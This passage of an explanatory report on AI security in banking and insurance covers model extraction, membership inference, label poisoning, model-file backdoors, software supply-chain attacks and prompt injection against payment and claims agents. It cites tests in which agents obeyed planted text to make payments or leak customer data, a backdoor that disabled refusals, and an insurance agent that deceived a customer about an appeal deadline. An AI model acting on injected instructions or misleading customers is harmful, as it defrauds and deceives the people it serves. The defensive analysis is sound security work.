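Limiting the number of queries also leaves accuracy unchanged, but no practical limit would protect a four-feature logistic model that returns exact scores, because five scores are enough to copy it and honest customers often ask for five quotes. Limits are more useful for tree models, unless the attacker spreads the queries over many accounts. Monitoring software can look for suspicious series of queries, but a price comparison website may send thousands of legitimate ones.

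### Was this person in the training data?

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, such as a copy of someone's loan application, tries to find out whether the lender's model was trained on it. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so the attacker tests whether the model is unusually confident about this one.

To find out what is usual, the attacker trains many models of his own, called shadow models, on similar data. Half of them include the record and half do not. He then submits the record to the lender's model and compares its confidence, s, with both groups:

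Λ = P(s | record included) / P(s | record left out)

Suppose the logit of the confidence averages 3 when the record is included in the training data and 2 when it is not, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The lender's model gives 3.1, which is a confidence of 96%. If both groups follow a bell curve, a logit of 3.1 is about 11 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. But if the attacker initially thought there was a 1% chance that the record was included, this result raises that chance to only about 10%.

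This method, the likelihood ratio attack, is among the strongest known, but it demands a lot from an outsider. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) states that it requires many shadow models and detailed knowledge of how the owner trained the real one. A bank's own staff could meet both requirements much more easily than an outsider could.

Average accuracy is a misleading measure of such attacks. Suppose two attacks are tested on 1,000 people who are in the training data and 1,000 who are not. The first identifies ten members with certainty and guesses about everyone else, so its accuracy is about 50%. The second is right 60% of the time but never identifies anyone with certainty. Average accuracy ranks the second attack higher, even though only the first exposes anyone with certainty. *Finding Connections* (2026) therefore uses the true-positive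 rate at a very low false-positive rate as its main measure, which is the share of members an attack identifies when it mislabels, for example, only one non-member in 1,000.

*Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) reports such figures for a program that generates artificial records rather than a scoring model. On data about online shoppers, the attack found 75.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% and 55.8% at 0.1%. On a dataset called Default, apparently about credit card customers, it found 5.7% at 1% and 0.1% at 0.1%, and the second result is no better than guessing. Default had more than twice as many rows, and the attack worked better on it when the researchers cut it to the size of the shopping data, so small portfolios may be more exposed.

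These rates matter most when few of the people tested are in the data. If an attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the data, the 1% setting on Default would correctly identify 57 of them and wrongly flag 990 other people. On the shopping data, the 0.1% setting would correctly identify 558 and wrongly flag 99.

Some published attacks are less effective than reported. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) rates an attack on credit data with a headline figure of 90% as unreliable. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that researchers have overstated the effectiveness of the likelihood ratio attack. The attack's precision fell substantially when few of the tested records were in the training data, and when the model's owner had taken ordinary steps to prevent overfitting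 (learning individual examples too closely). Those steps did not reduce the model's accuracy, so they are a sensible first defence.

The harm from a leak depends on who is in the training data. A fraud model may be trained on every customer of the bank, so learning that someone is in the data would reveal little more than that they bank there. If a model was trained only on granted loans, being in the data reveals that the person borrowed money, which an employer or spouse might not know. If an insurer trained a model only on disability claims, it would reveal that a policyholder had made one.

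Tabular foundation models, a newer type of model, come already trained and take a firm's labelled records as input each time they make a prediction. *TabPATE* (2026) reports that these models leak which records they were given, even when they return only a label.

### What differential privacy guarantees and what it costs

Preventing overfitting reduces leaks but guarantees nothing. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect the result of training. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of possible results S,

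P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The formula limits membership inference by capping an attack's true-positive rate at e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, the cap exceeds 100%, so the formula gives no useful guarantee at that false-positive rate, though real attacks may still fail.

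A firm achieves differential privacy by limiting each record's influence and adding random noise, which makes the model less accurate. Suppose a lender counts the defaults in a group of borrowers and adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the count is off by ten on average. This shifts the default rate by 0.05 percentage points in a group of 20,000 borrowers and by 5 points in a group of 200. A tree model uses many small groups, and the lender has to divide the total ε among all the calculations that involve the same person.

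The loss is likely to be worst for fraud models, because fraud is rare and a pattern may appear in only a few dozen cases. Differential privacy also does little to prevent extraction, because it hides individual records but doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model.

### How false labels get into financial data

Fraud labels arrive late, so a bank that retrains its model in March on February's payments will treat any fraud that customers have not yet disputed as legitimate. Some customers also dispute purchases they made, which the bank then records as fraud. Poisoned labels can be hard to tell apart from these everyday errors. Insurers also have few labelled fraud cases, and their models quickly go out of date, according to *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025). They therefore need new labels often, and each false label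 has a greater effect on the model.

Fraudsters may also corrupt a model through staged accounts. The U.S. Treasury describes synthetic identities, which are fake people assembled from several real people's details. Fraudsters use these identities to behave like normal customers for a long time, build up a credit history, take out large loans and disappear. Their aim is money, but until they disappear, their records may enter the training data as examples of good borrowers.

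Firms also buy data from brokers and other suppliers, so false records at one supplier can reach many lenders. The Treasury expected the integrity and origin of such data to become a significant concern. It also noted that insiders can harm AI systems more easily than outsiders because they have direct access.

An attacker may need only a few false labels. In one invented example, a bank holds payments from new devices in any price band where at least 10% of past payments were fraudulent.

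| Amount | Payments | Frauds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €200 | 6,000 | 60 | 1% |
| €200–399 | 2,500 | 100 | 4% |
| €400–599 | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |
| €600–799 | 400 | 64 | 16% |
| €800 or more | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The bank therefore holds payments of €400 or more. If a bribed investigator relabels 11 frauds in the third band as legitimate, the band's fraud share falls to 9.9% and the threshold rises to €600. Changing 0.11% of the labels lets thieves take up to €599 per payment instead of €399.

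A gang without an insider could make 101 purchases in that band on its own cards, confirming each one when the bank phones. This would lower the share to just under 10%. If the gang also owns the shop, it gets most of the money back.

The attack needs few false labels only because the third band was already close to the limit. Raising the threshold again, to €800, would take 25 more false labels in a band with only 64 frauds. An outsider would rarely know the bank's limits, which is one reason he might want to copy the model first.

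### What poisoning experiments have found

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed in 2012 that an attacker could degrade a model by adding false training data. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), Kure, Sarkar and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in a set of one million insurance claims and trained a random forest on the result. The share of frauds caught reportedly fell from 88% to 47%, and accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%.

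These figures cannot all be correct. The study also reports that the poisoned model wrongly flagged only 2.8% of honest claims. Accuracy could then be as low as 74.5% only if about 45% of all claims were fraudulent, and then about 93% of the model's alerts would be right, not the 38% the study reports. It is also unclear whether the researchers flipped 5% of the fraud labels or 5% of all labels. If 1% of claims were fraudulent, flipping 5% of the fraud labels would produce 500 false labels, while flipping 5% of all labels would produce 50,000. Zeng and colleagues repeat the fall from 88% to 47% in their survey as evidence of the danger to finance, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

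Another experiment makes such a collapse look less likely. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), researchers flipped up to 20% of the labels on images of handwritten digits. A random forest lost at most 0.75 percentage points of accuracy, while logistic regression lost about 7. However, the digits were spread over ten classes, while fraud data is far more lopsided.

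A random forest is much weaker against an attacker who wants to change one particular decision. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, added an exact copy of a chosen record to the training data with the wrong label. The tests covered 30 public datasets, including some on credit, card payments and company finances, with at most 2,400 training rows each. One such row reversed 98.7% of the random forest's correct predictions on the chosen records, compared with 52% for CatBoost, a type of gradient boosting, and 1.8% for logistic regression.

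A random forest can be the model that best resists random errors and also the easiest to manipulate about one person, probably because of how its trees learn. Each tree trains on a random sample that includes any given row about 63% of the time, and it keeps splitting the data until every final group has a single label. In most trees, the false copy therefore determines the prediction for the record it duplicates. In logistic regression, one row among 2,400 barely changes the weights.

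Alparslan mainly attacked two tabular foundation models. One false row reversed 53% of the correct predictions in one and 65% in the other, and three rows reversed nearly all of them. The results varied between datasets. The published averages imply that one row reversed only about 15% of the second model's predictions on the credit data, but about two-thirds on the card payments.

Accuracy on the other records hardly changed, so an ordinary test before deployment would not reveal the attack. The attacker could also delete the false row after the prediction, because these models do not store their input data. But the attack requires write access to the data and knowledge of every detail of the future application, both of which an insider helping a borrower might have.

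### Defences against false labels

A simple check for duplicates would catch an exact copy, as Alparslan points out, though an attacker could try changing a few details. A bank could also require every end group in a tree to contain at least 50 records, so that no single record could determine the prediction, but the model would then miss fraud patterns with only a few known cases.

If the bank waits for disputes to arrive before training on a month's payments, the labels are cleaner, but the model learns about new frauds months late. A record of where each row came from and who labelled it, known as data provenance, lets the bank remove everything from a corrupt supplier or investigator and retrain the model. Keeping this record doesn't directly affect accuracy, but removing a source also discards its uncorrupted rows.

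Label audits work best when the bank targets what it checks. In the example above, a random audit of 5% of the payments would have a 43% chance of including at least one of the 11 false labels. Rechecking the 1,000 payments in the band just above the threshold would include all 11.

Banks can also look for labels that differ sharply from the model's predictions, but these labels may be correct. *ITBoost* (2026) explains that boosting concentrates on the records it gets most wrong and cannot distinguish false labels from real but difficult cases. If a bank automatically deletes these records, it may lose its only examples of a new type of fraud. An investigator should review them first, which leaves less time for current alerts.

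### Models that several banks train together

The Treasury found in 2024 that financial firms shared little fraud data, which left small banks with too few examples to train good models. Federated learning lets banks train a model together without exchanging customer records. A coordinator sends out the current model, each bank adjusts the weights using its own customer data, and the coordinator averages the results. Zeng and colleagues point out that privacy rules prevent the coordinator from inspecting the data behind each bank's adjustments. A dishonest or hacked bank can therefore send false adjustments.

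Suppose ten banks are training the toy fraud model and nine of them return a weight of 1.5 for a new device. An attacker at the tenth can lower the shared weight to 1.0 by returning −3.5, since the average is then (9 × 1.5 − 3.5) / 10 = 1.0. A thief with a new device could then spend €125 more per payment at every bank in the group.

The coordinator can greatly reduce the attacker's influence, but not remove it, by using a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest value of each weight before averaging. The −3.5 would then have no effect. But honest banks' weights will vary, and if they are evenly spread between 1.2 and 1.8, the attacker can send 1.2 and still lower the average by about 0.04, which is worth about €9 per payment.

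Trimming can also make the shared model less accurate, because the coordinator may discard values from an honest bank with unusual customers. If a new fraud appears first at a small regional bank, the other members may not learn about it from the shared model. With differential privacy, each bank can add noise to its weights to protect its customers' data from the other members, but the noise also makes a false contribution harder to recognise.

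## How can a downloaded model or library carry an attack into a bank?

Banks that train a model together know who the other members are, but they know much less about most of the other outsiders whose work goes into their models. Banks' data scientists and suppliers download code, data and ready-trained models from public websites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model.

| What the bank imports | Example | What the bank can inspect |
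|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | A language model that summarises fraud cases | The file, but rarely the training data |
| Datasets | Loan records from a data broker | The rows, but often not how the broker collected them |
| Open-source libraries | The code that trains a gradient boosting model | All of the code, though few banks have time to read it |
| Hosted model services | A chatbot model on a supplier's computers | Only the answers |
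| Models inside a supplier's product | Software that compares a selfie with a passport | Usually only the results |

If an attacker tampers with one of these imports, the bank's own staff or software downloads the harmful file, so the attacker does not have to break into the bank. Corrupted datasets work like the false labels in the previous section. Model files and libraries can do other kinds of damage, because some run code on the bank's computers.

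### Model files that run code

A program that is using a model holds it in memory as linked objects, such as trees, lists and numbers. To save the model to a file, the program converts these objects into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialisation. Loading the file turns the bytes back into objects.

Python, the main programming language for machine learning, has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects. A pickle file is a short program with instructions for rebuilding the objects, and the loading software carries them out in order. Most of the instructions are harmless, such as "take this number" or "put these five items in a list", but one kind looks up a function by name and calls it. Pickle needs this kind because Python can rebuild some objects only by running code. For example, it rebuilds a date by calling the function that creates dates.

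The format lets a file name any function, so an attacker can name one that starts other programs and use it to install malware or copy passwords. The function runs while the file loads, with the permissions of the person who loaded it. The rest of the file can still rebuild a working model, so a data scientist may notice nothing wrong.

Pickle is common for the kinds of model that banks use. Data scientists often save random forests with pickle, and PyTorch, a popular neural network library, uses it in its standard files. Since 2025, PyTorch has by default allowed only a limited set of functions when it loads these files.

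Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, removes this route by storing only numbers and a header that lists the name, type, dimensions and position of each block of numbers. The toy fraud model's four weights and constant would take up 20 bytes, at four bytes each, plus the header. The loader copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker would have to find a bug in the loader itself.

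The weights in a safetensors file need code that combines them into a model. For well-known models, an established library provides this code. But some publishers supply their own code with the weights, and running it brings back the risk that safetensors removed. Safetensors also suits neural networks better than tree models, which consist of questions as well as numbers. Some gradient boosting libraries can save their trees as structured text, which is similarly safe to load. A bank that has to use an outside pickle file can first load it on an isolated computer that holds no passwords or customer data.

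### Backdoors without malicious code

A model file can contain a backdoor even if it holds only numbers. In the first section's example, a fraud model gave a payment at an electronics shop a sum of 1.6 and a score of 0.83. Someone who can edit the model file could add a tree that checks whether the payment goes to a particular shop and whether the amount is exactly €480.37. If both conditions are met, the tree adds −6 to the sum, which falls to −4.4 and gives a score of 0.01. The tree adds 0 for every other payment, so those scores stay the same.

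Ordinary testing would probably miss this. If one payment in ten million meets both conditions, a test on a million past payments has about a 10% chance of including one. If the test did include one, the result would look like a single ordinary mistake.

An auditor could in principle find the extra tree by reading the file. A neural network is harder to check because a backdoor may be spread over millions of weights, none of which can be interpreted on its own. Attackers usually create such a backdoor by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the answer they want. If a bank later fine-tunes the model by training it further on the bank's own data, the weights change and the backdoor may stop working.

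HiddenLayer's researchers found a method that avoids this problem for the attacker. ShadowLogic changes the model's computational graph, which HiddenLayer describes as the control flow that a model follows in normal operation. The graph specifies operations such as matrix multiplication and the order in which data passes through them. In simplified form, the altered model calculates

g(x) = t(x) · a + (1 − t(x)) · f(x)

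Here f is the original model, a is the answer the attacker wants, and t(x) is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The second term is zero unless the trigger is present, in which case it replaces the original answer with the attacker's. This is ordinary arithmetic, so software that looks for malicious code may find nothing. A later section on model scanners covers this problem.

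HiddenLayer says that these backdoors survive fine-tuning, which is plausible because fine-tuning adjusts the weights inside f and can leave t and a unchanged. Ring and Divyanshu (2025) add in *Persistent Backdoors* that a compromised model stays compromised after conversion to another format. The bank should be able to remove a backdoor that exists only in the graph by loading only the weights and taking the graph from a trusted library, but this would not remove a backdoor in the weights.

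*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) tested the method on Phi-3 and Llama 3.2, two language models whose weights are public. A trigger phrase in the prompt switched off the models' refusals, and the attack succeeded for more than 60% of malicious requests. Employees of a company that sells model security software ran this test in a laboratory, on chatbots rather than fraud or credit models. A similar backdoor might work more reliably in a scoring model, because the attacker only has to replace one number instead of steering a whole conversation.

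### Compromised libraries

Python developers get most of their libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository that anyone can publish to. A single command downloads a library and all the other libraries it needs. A bank that chooses one library may therefore install dozens of others that nobody there has heard of.

The simplest attack is to publish a new package with a name similar to a popular one and wait for a developer to mistype the popular name. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on the site arrives in new packages, and developers create 700 to 800 new projects there every day. A bank can block most look-alikes by letting its developers install only packages from an approved list.

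That list does not help when attackers put malware into a new version of a genuine package. They can do this by taking over the project's release process or by stealing its developers' passwords and access keys. The malware often steals more keys from the people who install it, and some of those people maintain packages of their own, so each theft can lead to another.

In December 2024, an attacker caused four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a library for recognising objects in images, to be published. The attacker tampered with the project's automated release process, so the project itself published the first two. The attacker then published the other two with an old access key that the project had never cancelled, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). One of the first two versions remained available for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request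 Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

The malware used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency, as Schulz, Tracey and colleagues report in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (2024). Mining consumes the victim's electricity and computing time, but the attackers could have used the same access to steal data. The number of victims is unclear. Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* gives a figure of almost 60 million downloads, but this covers all versions of the library, and most of those downloads were of safe versions.

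In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to language models from different suppliers. LiteLLM is a valuable target because it often holds the company's keys for all of those suppliers. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) describes how, five days earlier, the group had published a malicious version of Trivy, a tool developers use to scan software for weaknesses. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy automatically, and the attackers stole the keys that LiteLLM used to publish its releases.

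The LiteLLM malware collected passwords and keys for cloud services, code repositories and AI suppliers. One of the two versions could run whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM, according to CyberInsider's *LiteLLM breach data shows supply chain attack impacted 2488 firms*.

Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's founders Dholakia and Jaff, gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more believable. All versions of LiteLLM together normally had about 1,700 downloads a minute, and 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be about 3,000 a minute. Over two and a half hours, they would be about 780 a minute, nearly half the normal rate, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations automatically took the newest version.

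In August, the security company Hudson Rock obtained an archive of the stolen data. Its report, *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026*, links 118,829 records from automated software builds to 2,488 corporate domains. Many other files contained working passwords but nothing to identify their owner, so some victims may not know they are affected. Help Net Security quotes Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, as saying he had confirmed the data with several victims. According to TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data*, he also found that some keys still worked almost five months after the attack, although the organisation concerned said it had replaced them.

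After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process and replaced its permanent publishing key with short-lived ones. In October 2026, an attacker took control of the new process. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace this to a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. Staff noticed and removed the file containing the key, but they never cancelled the key itself.

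In October the attacker used it to get into an internal system, where he found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. The token gave him control of all the company's code repositories, and he then stole tokens from two engineers. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule the same week to publish fixes faster. The attacker could therefore request a release as one employee and approve it as another. Jensen and Wang point out that he could have removed the rule himself with the owner's token.

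The malicious version stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. Docker images, ready-to-run copies of the software, were available for about 50 minutes longer, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Even users who asked for the image labelled "main-stable" received the malware. The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, as Martin reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026). Within about four and a half hours of publishing the package, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud logins.

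In May 2026, the security company Aikido found a malicious version of the Python package of Mistral, a French AI developer. The same attack campaign affected more than 170 JavaScript packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* relays the finding and says that LiteLLM was not affected because it does not use the Mistral package.

### Did these attacks reach financial firms?

The March attack on LiteLLM probably exposed some financial firms, but the public evidence does not confirm that it led to a breach at any bank or insurer. CloudSEK (2026), a security company that analysed the attack, lists banking among the exposed sectors. The organisations it matched with high confidence include S&P Global, which sells credit ratings and financial data, and London Stock Exchange Group. CloudSEK stresses that a match does not prove that anyone broke into the organisation or stole its data.

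There is slightly more evidence about S&P Global. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* reports that the archive contained S&P Global's keys. A ransomware group also listed S&P Global on its website and claimed to have taken 250 GB of data. Criminals have reasons to exaggerate, and CyberInsider advises treating the named companies as exposed rather than breached unless they confirm a breach. 24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць*, a Ukrainian news report based on TechRadar's, also names the reinsurer Munich Re, but a second-hand list is weak evidence.

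The best-documented consequences were at Mercor, a company outside finance that hires contractors to help train AI models. Mercor confirmed that the March attack had affected it. According to Hudson Rock, attackers reportedly took about four terabytes of data, including the Social Security numbers and biometric data of more than 40,000 contractors. A bank that checks identities with selfies and passports holds the same kinds of data about its customers.

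The damage a malicious package could do in a bank depends on what the affected computer can reach. Brauchler reports that in assessments of financial firms, his company regularly finds AI systems that share infrastructure with other services, hold passwords to internal applications and have more permissions than they need. In a bank with such systems, malware in a library used by the customer-service chatbot might reach account records or the fraud model's training data. An attacker could then corrupt the data's labels or copy the fraud model without querying it.

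### How banks can avoid malicious versions

A bank can use a lock file, which records the exact version of every library and a hash of each library file, a short code calculated from its contents. The installer rejects any file that doesn't match its recorded hash. A bank that had locked an earlier version of LiteLLM would not have received the malicious versions automatically. But it has to update its libraries eventually, and it could then lock in a malicious version.

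PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, in which the bank refuses any version published in, say, the past three days. The malicious versions of Ultralytics and LiteLLM were all gone well within that time. But the bank would also wait three days for urgent security fixes, unless it made an exception for them. A cooldown also relies on someone else finding the malware first. In March, PyPI received 13 reports from users. If everyone waited three days, security researchers would have to find malware by inspecting new packages themselves.

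These measures would not help a bank whose supplier installs the malicious version.

### Models inside suppliers' products

With an open-source library, the bank can at least read the code and decide when to update. If it buys a product with a model inside, it typically sends in data and gets back a result. It may not know which libraries the product uses, who trained the model or when the supplier last changed it. Suppliers are understandably secretive, because a customer with the weights could copy the model, and so could anyone who broke into the customer's systems.

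The bank can still test the product from outside, but this is a poor way to find a backdoor. If only one input in ten million triggers the backdoor, the bank would need about 30 million random tests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. At one cent per query, that would cost about €300,000. The supplier can also replace the model the day after the test. It may also have bought the model from another company and be unable to answer the bank's questions.

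Suppliers provide more than half of the AI systems that British firms rate as most important, according to the 2026 survey described in the first section. Many of these firms are likely to depend on the same few suppliers. Training a large language model costs more than most banks can justify, and only a few developers make the most capable ones. In fraud detection, a supplier that serves many banks sees more fraud and can train a better model, which attracts more banks. Bank staff also have to vet every new supplier, so it is easier to choose one that other banks have approved.

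Developers also choose libraries by popularity, because popular ones tend to have better documentation and more people looking for bugs. The security company Socket put downloads of the LiteLLM library at about 23 million a week, according to Help Net Security. Because LiteLLM is so widely used, malicious versions available for less than three hours could expose about 2,500 organisations.

Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. If ten banks each use a different supplier, the expected number of affected banks is 0.1 a year, and it is almost impossible for all ten to be hit in the same year. If all ten use the same supplier, the expected number is still 0.1, but there is a 1% chance that every bank is hit in the same year. A single bank may see no difference, but sharing a supplier is much worse for customers and regulators, because people whose bank has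 stopped processing payments cannot switch to another one.

Using two suppliers reduces this risk only if they are independent. Two chatbot products with different names may run the same language model through the same gateway. A bank can ask each supplier for a list of its components, often called a software bill of materials, and compare the lists. It can also require prompt notice of security incidents and model changes. Giving each product access only to the data it needs limits the damage from an attack, even when the supplier does not know it has been compromised.

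## What can attackers do to chatbots and agents that handle money or claims?

A bank can limit what each product can access, but a customer-service agent is of little use unless it can look up accounts, change details or start payments. Attackers who can get their own text into the model's input can misuse those powers without tampering with any file or library.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

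A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next:

P(next token | bank's instructions, customer's request, documents, reply so far)

The software joins the bank's instructions and other text, such as invoices, into one long sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the bank's instructions priority, but this is a learned tendency that other text can outweigh. Developers cannot make the model ignore documents, because it has to read an invoice to find the amount.

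In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares prompt injection to an older attack on databases. An attacker could type a database command into the name field of a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database treats anything in the name field as a name. David C argues that language models have no such separation and that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an attacker can trick it into using powers the attacker doesn't have.

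In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the malicious text into the chat, for example a claim to be a bank employee running a test. The bank usually knows which customer is logged in, so it can restrict the agent to that customer's accounts.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a document, e-mail or web page that the agent later reads while working for someone else. The agent then acts on them with that person's permissions. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test in which a customer asked a banking agent how much he had spent on a New Year's gift. The agent looked up his recent transactions, and the subject line of one contained an instruction to send money to an unknown account. An agent running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, made the payment and answered the question correctly, so the customer would have had no reason to suspect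 anything. At a real bank, an attacker could plant such an instruction by sending the customer a few cents and writing it in the payment's subject line.

### A claim with a hidden instruction

In an invented example, a policyholder claims €1,800 for a burst pipe and attaches a plumber's invoice. The insurer's agent can read claims, look up customers, send e-mails and make payments. The invoice contains an instruction to the agent, in white text on a white background, to pay €9,800 into a different account.

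1. The agent opens the claim and finds the policy limit, €10,000, and the customer's bank account.
2. It calls a tool that extracts the text of the invoice. The tool ignores colour, so it returns the white text along with everything else.
3. The model generates the next step. If the hidden text outweighs the insurer's instructions, this is a call to the payment tool with the new account and €9,800.
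4. The payment software carries out the call because the agent has permission to make payments.

Limited permissions would stop the attack at step 3. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A plumber cannot pay out claims, so an agent that has read his invoice should only be able to propose a payment. The same rule would have prevented a failure reported in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026). Testers asked a customer-service agent running on GPT-5.2 to summarise a forum thread. Planted instructions made the agent also refund a non-refundable gift-card order.

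The payment software would stop the attack at step 4 if it compared the payee's account with the one the customer verified before making the claim. It can also compare the amount with the policy, but that wouldn't help in this example because €9,800 is within the coverage. *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) proposes a claims agent that keeps each payout within the policy's coverage and sends claims with high fraud scores for extra screening. These checks have to run outside the model, because an attacker can also plant text instructing the model to skip them. One attack in *LivePI* (2026) uses an urgent note to press an agent into transferring cryptocurrency without the user's normal confirmation.

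Human approval can also stop the payment before step 4. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends it for high-risk actions. The reviewer needs to see the payee, the amount and the original invoice, because the hidden text may have influenced the agent's summary. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) suggests a way to record approvals for an agent that sends e-mails. A server outside the agent's control stores the approved recipient and a hash of the attachment. An insurer could do the same with the payee and amount, so that an approval for €1,800 would not be valid for €9,800.

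If the insurer makes 400 payments a day and staff take three minutes to review and approve each one, it needs 20 hours of staff time a day. It could let payments under €500 through automatically, but attackers would then ask for slightly less, such as €490.

The hidden text could also contain other instructions, and the same controls would not stop all of them.

| Hidden instruction | Limited permissions | Check of payee and amount | Human approval of payments |
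|---|---|---|---|
| Pay €9,800 into a new account | Stop it if the agent can only propose payments | Stops it | Stops it if the reviewer notices the new account |
| Pay €2,400 into the customer's own account | No effect if the agent may propose any amount | Stops it only if the software compares the amount with the invoice | Stops it if the reviewer reads the invoice |
| E-mail another customer's record to the attacker | Stop it if the agent can open only this claim | No effect | No effect |
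| Mark missing photographs as received | No effect | No effect | Stops it if the reviewer looks for the photographs |

The last instruction is the hardest to stop with software because the agent uses only the tools it should, but records the wrong result. One partial solution is to take the coverage decision away from the language model. *ATA* (2025) translates an insurance policy's terms into formal logic, so that a program can work out whether a claim is covered. Hidden text cannot change those rules, but other software has to turn the claim into facts first. If a language model does this, hidden text could still add a false fact about the photographs.

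### Attacks and wrong answers

Security failures include disclosing customer data and using tools without authorisation. Quality failures, such as wrong financial advice, can happen without an attack. Companies such as Giskard test for both, but the two kinds of failure have different remedies.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes an insurance agent that gave a false answer without any outside attacker. A simulated customer asked the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, how to appeal the insurer's refusal to pay for an MRI scan. The agent falsely replied that the deadline had passed. Limiting the agent's tools would not have helped, because the harm came from the reply itself. The insurer would have to check such replies against the customer's actual rights.

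An attack can also cause the same wrong answer. For example, a fund company could hide text in a brochure to make an agent recommend its fund to every customer. The bank would then have a security problem that looks like poor advice, and testing the agent only with clean documents would not reveal it.

Researchers who test agents therefore usually report two figures. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent does what the attacker wants, and utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Both are needed because an agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero but would complete no legitimate tasks.

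### Tests with planted text

Much of the research on banking agents builds on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It gives agents simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software. The banking part has 11 tools, 16 user tasks (such as paying a bill described in a file) and nine attacker goals (such as sending the attacker as much money as possible). Combining every task with every goal gives 144 banking tests.

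Across all four kinds of software, the main attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of tests when the planted text correctly named the user and the model. When it named the wrong model, the rate fell to 23.7%. For most of the ten models, the share of tasks completed fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack.

One defence made the agent choose its tools before it read any outside text, which lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. This works well for an agent that only has to summarise transactions, because it never selects the payment tool. It fails when the user's task and the attack need the same tools, as they did in 17% of the tests. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a bill, an attacker only has to change the account number.

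Another defence scanned what the tools returned and stopped the agent if it found signs of an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o completed 78% of banking tasks under attack with no defence and 34% with this detector. Some of that drop is intentional, because a bank may want the agent to stop when someone attacks it. The tests also understate how useful agents are. In at least one, the planted text replaced the bill, so no agent could have paid it correctly.

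*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) used the same 16 banking tasks to test data theft on six models dating from 2023 to 2025. The planted text instructed the agent to e-mail the customer's details to the attacker. The attack succeeded about 20% of the time against most models and 40% of the time against Llama-4 (17B). Most models' task completion rates fell by 15 to 50 percentage points under attack.

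The models leaked passwords much less often than other data. Attacks aimed only at a password always failed, except against Llama-4. Attacks aimed instead at other details, such as the account balance and address, succeeded in 93% of tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training probably explains the difference. Protecting passwords alone is not enough, because a fraudster who knows a customer's exact balance can use it to pose as the bank on the phone.

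Newer models usually ignore simple planted commands. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested each model 896 times, using banking and other tools. Simple commands succeeded in at most 0.1% of tests for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, for which they succeeded in 13.4%.

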